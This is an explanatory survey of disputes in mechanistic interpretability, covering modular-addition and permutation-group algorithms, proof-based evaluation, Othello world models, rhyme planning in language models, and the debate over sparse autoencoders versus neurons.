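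A dial with an odd number of positions has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs get very small logits. The network compensates by using several dials, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually closer together on another. The constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one dial and 91.4% accurate with three. The ordinary-attention network reached 100% with three.

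They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetry* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the representations of the two numbers, E_a and E_b. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b, averaged over many inputs and answers. If the network uses only the sum of the two points, moving either point has the same effect, and the measure is 1. In a Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is.

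*Distance irrelevance* is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the logit's standard deviation among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
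| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Zhong and colleagues' interpretation | Pizza | Clock |

### Why a good fit does not decide between them

In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues generated artificial outputs from each formula and fitted the other formula to them. Each formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's output.

This figure follows from the two formulas, which differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Over all pairs, the factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the squared correlation between the outputs is (2/π)² ÷ (1/2) = 8/π², or about 0.81. A researcher who had considered only the Clock would therefore get an impressive fit even on a perfect Pizza network.

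Comparing how well the two formulas fit can help if the network is clean enough. On the constant-attention network, Zhong and colleagues found that the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance on each dial and the Pizza formula 99%. Sager and colleagues' networks were messier. In those trained in the standard way, the Clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits, which is less than it would explain in a perfect Pizza network.

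Two tests nevertheless gave them good reason to reject the Pizza explanation. Adding the Pizza terms to the Clock terms raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza output. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. Both tests measure a pattern that differs between the two formulas and that the overall fit does not isolate.

### Are Clock and Pizza the same algorithm?

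McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the two transformers differ in any important way. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they proposed that both follow a procedure like the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, any number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. Each dial in a network similarly narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on that dial, and a few dials leave only one candidate. The number of dials needed grows only with the logarithm of p. Clock and Pizza are the same at this level of description, but McCracken and colleagues still regarded them as very different ways of carrying out the procedure.

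In December 2025, several of the same researchers went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that the two transformers Zhong and colleagues had studied use the same algorithm, with equivalent representations. According to their appendix, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs, which were those two transformers and two designs without attention. One of the designs without attention added the representations of the two numbers, and the other kept them side by side.

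They grouped together all the units in the first MLP layer that responded to the same frequency. Before the non-linear function, each unit computes roughly

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂).

The *phases* φ₁ and φ₂ determine which values of a and b activate the unit most. If the two phases are equal in every unit, the group's activations depend only on the sum of the two points on the dial, which is twice their midpoint. When plotted, they fill a disc, as the Pizza account predicts. If the phases vary independently, the group's activations preserve the positions of both numbers and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of the two numbers flattens the torus into the disc.

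In both transformers the phases were usually close to equal. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two designs were about 0.03 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the design that keeps the numbers side by side. The researchers also downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Clock and Pizza. Both had the disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. This is the most telling result because one of those networks was supposed to be a Clock.

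"Same" has a narrow and a broad meaning here. In the narrow sense, the two transformers have the same disc in their first MLP layer. This is a substantial finding that could have turned out otherwise. In the broad sense, all four designs approximate one function, which takes a pair of angles to their sum:

(cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v) → (cos(u + v), sin(u + v)).

They do this through a torus or a linear projection of it. This claim is much weaker, because any network that places its inputs on circles and gets the right answers has to approximate that function somehow. Under this claim, the side-by-side design also counts as the same, although it has a torus where the others have a disc.

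Zhong and colleagues' measurements were correct. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated gradient symmetry for every combination of inputs and answer instead of 100 random ones, the two transformers overlapped substantially, but the difference between them was still statistically significant. They attribute this difference to the phases, because networks with constant attention have more difficulty learning unequal phases. They also found that ordinary attention acts as a weak non-linear layer, so a few units in the ordinary-attention network also respond to the summed angle, and the network does a little of what the Clock account describes.

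### How the phases connect the two formulas

Research on how these networks learn helps explain what the two measures detected. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that add the two inputs, so that each unit has a single input phase φ. They found that the unit's output weights follow cos(wc + 2φ). *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a similar rule for networks with separate input phases φ₁ and φ₂, whose sum is the output phase.

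Suppose that units square their input, a simplification that He and colleagues use in their proofs, and that the phases are spread evenly. One can then add up the contributions of all the units with standard trigonometric identities. Apart from a constant factor, the result is:

- with equal phases, cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c))
- with independent phases, cos(w(a + b − c)).

Equal phases give the Pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value, independent phases give the Clock formula, and intermediate phases give intermediate outputs. A network can therefore produce the Clock's output without its attention layer calculating the summed angle. This probably explains why Sager and colleagues' networks looked like Clocks, because those networks have separate input weights for the two numbers and so their phases can differ.

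Researchers largely settled what the two transformers do by examining whole groups of units, both in many networks and in the original examples, but this did not settle how much two networks can differ and still count as using the same algorithm. For instance, Sager and colleagues describe all their successful networks as using one algorithm, although the effective number of units varied from about 154 to 254 out of 256 depending on how they trained the network.

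*Attacking the Representation Manifold* tested the torus-to-circle account's prediction that the most efficient way to make a network fail with a small change to its representations is to target the frequencies it uses. Experiments confirmed the prediction. But the network also relies on those frequencies in the Clock and Pizza accounts, so the result mainly supports what all three accounts have in common.

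### Permutations as matrices

The other dispute concerns permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five cards have 120 permutations, and doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single permutation. The network receives two permutations and must output the combined one, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call a set with an operation of this kind a *group*, and the permutations of five objects form the group S₅. Addition modulo p also forms a group, but when permutations are combined, the result usually depends on their order.

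In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed an algorithm for any finite group. It replaces each permutation with a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to carrying out the permutations in turn. The simplest choice is a 5 × 5 grid with a 1 for each card, in the column for its old place and the row for its new one, and zeros elsewhere. The sum of the diagonal, called the *trace*, is the number of cards that stay in place.

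To check whether c is the result of combining a and b, multiply the matrices for a and b by the matrix that undoes c. If c is right, every card returns to its place and the trace is 5. If c differs from the right answer by one swap, the trace is 3. Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network computes logits of this form,

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where ρ(a) is the matrix for a and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. A system of matrices like this is a *representation* of the group. The networks use irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller independent ones. Their main network used two: the "standard" representation, which consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and the "sign", a single number that is 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

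These two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 logits. Keeping only the part of the logits they predicted lowered the test loss by 70%.

### Permutations as facts about single cards

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same architecture and task but came to a different conclusion. They noticed that each permutation's contribution to a unit, before the non-linear function, took only a few distinct values. In their account, each unit checks a simple fact about the result, such as whether card 1 ends up in fifth place.

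One of the permutations moves card 1 to some place i, and the other moves the card in some place j to fifth place. Card 1 ends up fifth only if i and j are the same. To test this, the unit assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracts the value for j from the value for i. If the difference is zero, card 1 is fifth. A positive difference activates the unit, which shows that card 1 is not fifth. The non-linear function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed to detect negative differences. There are 25 such facts, one for each combination of card and place, and they are enough to identify any permutation.

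The permutations that send card 1 to fifth place form a *coset*, a set obtained by combining every member of a smaller group with one fixed permutation. Here the smaller group consists of the permutations that leave card 1 where it is. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅. Removing all the units that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them.

They also tested the account with interventions. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contributions reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only a zero difference matters. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, so that negative differences also activate the unit, lowered the loss, which the representation account gave no reason to expect.

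The two accounts predict much the same logits. If c agrees with the true result about where three cards go, then carrying out the true result and undoing c leaves those three cards in place, so the trace is 3. A network that only counts agreements about single cards would therefore multiply no matrices and still produce the logits that Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Stander and colleagues looked for matrix multiplication inside their networks and found it only for the sign, where it amounts to multiplying 1s and −1s.

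### An explanation that includes both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both groups had correctly described individual units but that neither had explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how ReLU units could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had left many weights unspecified, and some sets of values that cancel in the right cases would still leave a network inaccurate.

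The missing structure is easiest to picture with four cards. If each corner of a tetrahedron stands for a card, every permutation of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. For five cards, the shape has five corners and exists in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that the weights of the units are built from such corners, with at least one unit for every ordered pair of corners p and q. For inputs x and y, the logit of a possible answer z is approximately a sum over these pairs:

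f(z) = −Σ ReLU[v · (p − q)] × (p · ρ(x⁻¹ z y⁻¹) q).

Here v is a fixed direction. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹ z y⁻¹ is the permutation that changes nothing, so its matrix leaves q unchanged. Pairs with p = q then contribute nothing, because ReLU[0] = 0. Two different corners point away from each other, so their product p · q is negative, and the minus sign makes their contribution positive. A wrong answer moves some corner q onto a different corner p, which makes the product large and positive and lowers the logit.

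Weights built in this way have both properties that the earlier researchers described. They are combinations of the entries of one irreducible representation, and they are constant on cosets because a permutation that leaves a corner in place does not change the value. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any function on the group with both properties must have this form. Their account explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The standard representation needs only 5² = 25 units, but the other needs a shape with ten corners and therefore 100 units.

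### Why training produces these solutions

Knowing how a finished network works does not explain why training produced it. For modular addition, He and colleagues describe a competition among frequencies inside each unit. The unit's random initial weights contain every frequency, and the one that starts out strongest, with its input and output phases best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the rest until it is the only one left. Their proof describes the weights in terms of frequencies from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) objects that this assumes the frequencies, which most need explaining, and tries to derive them from statistics of the training data.

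*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to every finite group. It proved that training drives each unit towards a single irreducible representation and a particularly simple set of weights, which a pair of vectors can describe. This is the form v · ρ(x)p that Wu and colleagues had found. The result supports the part of the explanation that came from Chughtai and colleagues. The theorem does not show that the vectors are corners of a shape, which is the property that produces the cosets. It also assumes training on every possible pair and units that square their input, whereas the disputed networks used ReLU.

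### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account cannot describe, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing such interventions is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right, although failing them can show that it is wrong. For this reason, Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test of their own account than more interventions.

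They instead used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that if people really understand a network, they should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. They write a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound has to be valid even if the explanation is false. For permutations, the program has four steps:

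1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to any wrong one.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this possible error.

If the margin is 5 and the error is at most 3, the real network must also score the right answer highest, but if the error could be 6, the program cannot guarantee the result for that input. Under Wu and colleagues' explanation, the idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so a single forward pass gives the margin for all 14,400 inputs.

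*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method tests accuracy and simplicity together. A more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. The method also prevents researchers from crediting a network with the success of an idealised copy. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, researchers extracted phases from networks with 0.40% accuracy and used those phases to build idealised networks that reached 95.8%. This is evidence that the original networks contained useful structure, but a valid proof could not guarantee more than 0.40% accuracy for them.

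Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, and nearly all of the networks' answers were correct. Using their explanation, they proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate. The program that computed this bound took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input, and its advantage would grow with larger groups. They could not get a useful bound from either earlier account. The program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, because it had to assume the worst case for all the weights that the account leaves unspecified.

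A bound of 0% shows that the coset account, as Wu and colleagues formalised it, omits too much to explain why the networks are accurate. It does not refute the account, and they say that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

### The networks that remain unexplained

The new explanation also failed for many networks. In 45 of the other 55, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from it, and the guaranteed accuracy was close to 0%. In some, the direction v differed between pairs of corners. These networks had larger weights and a higher loss, so training may have stopped at a worse solution. In others, units for some pairs of corners were missing. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, but they did not show how. The last ten or so had neither departure, but their guaranteed accuracy was still below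 95%.

All of these networks solve the task, and all follow both representations and cosets. This partly settles the dispute between the two earlier accounts, since both describe real, compatible properties of the units. What the units compute together is well established for a little under half of the networks. In the rest, both accounts describe every unit correctly but are not enough to explain how the network solves the task.

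A tight bound is strong evidence that an explanation captures what makes a network accurate, but a different explanation could give an equally tight bound, so the problem of identifiability remains. No one has shown that the method works for large models either. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tested it on one-layer, attention-only transformers that find the largest number in a short list. Even there, the main obstacle was small, patternless differences between the explanation and the network. A proof has to assume that all such differences push the output in the worst direction, so their possible effects add up quickly. The paper suggests estimating their typical effect instead, which would give up the guarantee.

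## Disputes over what language models represent

Researchers with complete records of a network can still disagree about how to interpret them, because it is less clear what counts as representing a board, a plan or a concept than what counts as the right answer to a sum.

### A network that has only seen moves

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares. Each disc a player places must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A person would normally look at the board to know which moves are legal.

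*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes training a small transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, since the four in the centre start full. The data did not show the board, or state that the squares form a grid or that discs change colour. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

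To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The copy was wrong 0.02% of the time on the excluded games. It can't have memorised those games, but it could have learned local patterns of discs that also occur after other openings.

They then trained probes to read each square from the activations as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, misread at least 20.4% of squares. On an untrained network their error was 27% to 29%, so training the network seemed to have made little difference. Probes with a hidden layer of their own misread only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the untrained network. Adding the hidden layer barely helped on the untrained network, which suggests that the probes were not working out the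 board by themselves.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information. They chose one square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe read it as black:

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here x is the activations, p(x) is the probe's reading of them, B′ is the altered board, L measures how far the reading is from B′, and α is the step size. The adjustment resembles a training step, except that it changes the activations and leaves the weights fixed. The researchers repeated it at each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier activations that still encode the original board. If the network used its representation of the board, its predictions should have shifted to the moves that are legal on B′. The experiments indicated that altering the representation controls the network's output in this way.

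### From black and white to mine and yours

The failure of the linear probes suggested that the network encodes the board in a complicated way. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others found a simpler description by training linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards. Changing the activations along the probes' directions changed the network's moves.

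A little arithmetic shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t.

This is the XOR function with different symbols, and no weighted sum of m and t can compute it. If the network stores m in one direction and t in another, a linear probe can read ownership but not colour, while a probe with a hidden layer can combine the two to compute colour. The 2022 measurements correctly showed that colour was not linearly readable, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from them that the board was not linearly readable either.

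The linear result is also stronger evidence that the network itself computes the board. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps could themselves carry out an algorithm that the network did not run, which a linear probe is much less able to do.

### A board or a collection of rules?

A network can track an Othello board accurately without applying anything like the game's general rules. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that many of the network's neurons follow narrow if-then rules. One early-layer neuron detects that a player has just moved to A4 and that B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". On its own, this rule would sometimes be wrong because it does not check whose discs were on B4 and C4. Enough such rules could produce a nearly perfect board, although the network would have no single procedure for finding and flipping trapped discs.

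Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the position, to predict its activation. With at most four questions in a row, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then replaced rule-like neurons with their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons made its predictions much worse.

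It may help to set out where the two accounts make different predictions.

| Experiment | One board that later layers consult | Separate local rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the same position through different orders of moves | The predictions are the same | The predictions may differ |
| Change one square in the activations | Every move that depends on the square changes | Only moves covered by the affected rules change |
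| Remove the neurons for one pattern of discs | Moves that are legal for other reasons also suffer | Mainly moves that are legal through that pattern suffer |
| Present an unusual arrangement of discs | Errors are no more common than usual | Errors are more common where no rule fits |

The successful interventions on single squares support the first account. The third experiment, by Singh and colleagues, supports the second account. They chose two patterns that could each make a square legal, then removed the neurons for one of them. The method worked less well near the centre. On the other squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases where the move was legal through the targeted pattern, compared with 7.9% where it was legal through the other pattern. In most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so other neurons must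 contribute.

These findings are compatible if the network works in two stages. The decision trees took the state of each square as input, and they predicted the neurons about as well when Singh and colleagues supplied the board as read from the network's activations. The later layers therefore seem to apply their rules to a board that the earlier layers have computed. It is still unclear how the earlier layers compute it. Lin and colleagues' neuron suggests local rules, but Singh and colleagues also cite circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit simple rules. Different move orders and unusual positions would test this stage most directly.

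In another follow-up, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They learned linear maps between the models' final activations, in one version without information about which activations belonged to the same position, and report up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier probes. The result shows that different architectures arrive at similar representations, but networks that had learned the same local rules might also align well.

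One of their results is hard to reconcile with a complete board model. With the largest set of random games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time when it predicted one move, but 2.8% to 6.2% of the time when it had to produce two. If a model updates its board after its own move as it does after any other, the second move should be about as reliable as the first. The models may have had less reliable rules for the positions their own moves produced, though the errors could also come from the way the test generated two moves.

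### Does a model choose its rhyme in advance?

Researchers can use an Othello program to work out what should be on every square, but they have no independent record of what a language model has planned. When a model ends a line of verse with a rhyme, it may have chosen the word before starting the line and written towards it, or chosen it only on reaching the end.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of planning in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They studied this using a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that re-expresses the computation of a model's MLP layers through many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 30 million. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of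 the second line.

The researchers then suppressed those two features and added one for "green". This changed the last word of the line only when they did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder had missed some or because the model does not always plan.

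Nobody outside Anthropic could check this fully, because the model and the transcoder are private. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin tried similar experiments on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, using seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

In all seven combinations, adding a rhyme feature had an effect at only one position in the prompt, as in Claude, but the position was different. The prompts stopped just before the rhyme word, and the effect appeared at the last token (the second-to-last in one combination), never at the line break. The probability of the added word rose from almost zero to 0.48 and 0.85 in two combinations, but stayed below 0.01 in the other five, too low to change what the model would normally write.

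A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves nothing to plan, so Jacopin also stopped the prompt at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. Adding the feature for "around" at the line break made Gemma 2 2B begin 703 of 720 lines with "Around", but the rhyme did not change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still has the ending the poem called for.

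Jacopin also found no sign of a plan in the features at the line break. Among all the features active there, those that promote the coming rhyme were no more common than in the middle of a line. An earlier analysis had reported active rhyme features at the last token, but its code had read the activations from the wrong point in the layer. At the right point, the activations of those features were exactly zero.

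All of these tests depend on having the right features, so Jacopin ran another that used no features. Two poems were identical except for the last word of the third line, so they called for different rhymes. Patching the line break's entire state from one poem into the other, at every layer, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The line break's state differed between the poems, so it carried information about the previous word that Gemma did not use for the rhyme.

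### Why this is a partial replication

The original finding combined three claims: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the line break, and that features for the planned word are active there. Jacopin reproduced the first and found no support for the other two. The first does the least to distinguish planning from improvisation. When Jacopin added random features, they too usually had their largest effects at the last token, which is closest to the output. The rhyme features had much larger effects than the random ones in two combinations, but a model that chooses its rhymes at the last moment would respond in the same way.

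This does not refute the claim about Claude, as Jacopin acknowledges. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably 100 to 1,000 times larger than the open models, and Jacopin cites work by Hanna and Ameisen that found rhyme planning in the Qwen3 family, with stronger signs in larger models. The methods also differed. Anthropic started from a finished line and traced the features that led to it, while Jacopin looked for features that directly promote rhyming words. That search would have missed a more abstract plan. The patching experiment would have detected one, but Jacopin could run it on only one of the open models because the others did not rhyme reliably enough on suitable prompts.

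The choice of feature can also make a large difference. In one model, replacing the added feature with another plausible one increased its effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times. A failed replication could therefore mean either that the model has no plan or that the researcher picked a poor feature. Separating the effect of scale from the effect of the method would require applying the original tracing method to open models of several sizes.

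### How sparse autoencoders divide activations

Researchers who study rhyme planning have to decide what to look for inside the model, because a record of every activation does not determine which combinations of activations are worth treating as variables. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but many appear to be *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

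The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss the simplest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose a single number h equals the first feature minus the second, and neither feature is ever negative. If at most one feature is active at a time, the sign of h shows which one it is, and the absolute value of h is that feature's value. When both are active they interfere, so the scheme works well only if features are rarely active.

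A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features. It is a second network that computes

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

The first line calculates how active each feature fᵢ is from the activations x. The second rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's activity. The other symbols are numbers learned in training, which rewards the autoencoder for making x̂ close to x while using few features at a time. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than x has dimensions.

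Different dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well. The activation (3, 4) is 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which uses two features, but it is also 5 × (0.6, 0.8), a sparser description that uses one. Which dictionary an autoencoder learns depends on how often each combination of features occurs in the data, how many features the dictionary can hold and how strongly the training penalises extra features.

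The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of one language model, changing only the seed for the autoencoder's initial weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Because the language model was identical each time, a feature that appears with one seed and not another can't be counted as something the model itself uses without further evidence. Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's set of features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

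A feature that people can easily describe may also owe little to training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues as evidence that sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. This could happen because text contains sparse patterns that random layers largely preserve. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points but which scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Those scores therefore can't establish that an autoencoder has found what the network learned.

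Average scores can also hide problems with the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of autoencoders in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that the features that accounted for the most activity were harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the activity on each input, and in some cases more than 30%. An evaluation that counts every feature equally gives those ten almost no weight.

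### The case for returning to neurons

If dictionaries depend so much on how researchers train them, the network's own neurons are an appealing alternative, because everyone who downloads the weights gets the same ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that researchers can describe a language model's computation about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. This removed one of the main practical reasons to prefer a dictionary.

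In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped produce that evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to be a compact way of storing the feature for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

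Cammarata blames most of the other confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Under superposition, the smaller versions would be expected to pack unrelated things together.

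For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In Qwen3-32B, preliminary checks suggested that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. Some jobs look unrelated because a neuron's job has grown during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

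These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. The Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge could call those separate jobs. Including weaker activations makes most neurons look less tidy. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested whether those weak activations matter in a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

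Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, which they gave to another model. Using the description, that model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

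### What a neuron responds to and what it contributes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron contributes the token "John" in both cases, so it has a single, simple function when judged by its output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

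They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. This differs from the view that each fact has its own neuron. It also means that a clear description of each neuron may not be enough to predict the effect of removing one.

The figures of 90% and 1% measure different things, so they do not confirm each other. Which definition is better depends on the purpose. Explaining why a model wrote "John" requires knowing what the neuron contributes, but someone using the neuron to detect when the model is processing a question about hacking would get false alarms from discussions of the Bible.

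Three months earlier, in August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also from Anthropic, had still treated neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. One way to reconcile the two positions is to distinguish the neurons from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, but they all write to residual streams of only 768 numbers. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the residual stream, where it is needed much more, and not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, each neuron may be easy to describe while the connections between neurons remain hard to read. Turner and colleagues studied this difficulty with connections, in which components can appear connected even though the connection is useless or even harmful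 to the model.

### Can people understand a network made of understandable neurons?

According to a summary in *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. The same summary reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Even with a list of neurons and a short description of each, people would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

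The number of neurons involved is one measure of that difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needs per token to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models, though by a factor of only 1.4 in one of them.

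Goodfire's figure depends on which neurons are counted. Its test did not alter the "shared expert", which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included this expert and ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. In two other models with experts, the neurons looked selective partly because each expert receives tokens that the model has already sorted. Goodfire's model sorts tokens differently, and inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on it.

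These totals are for preserving nearly everything the model predicts on ordinary text. A circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller, so Arora and colleagues' result still matters. But even when the average loss is small, the damage on rare inputs can be serious. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions based on common text might miss a neuron's role in those situations.

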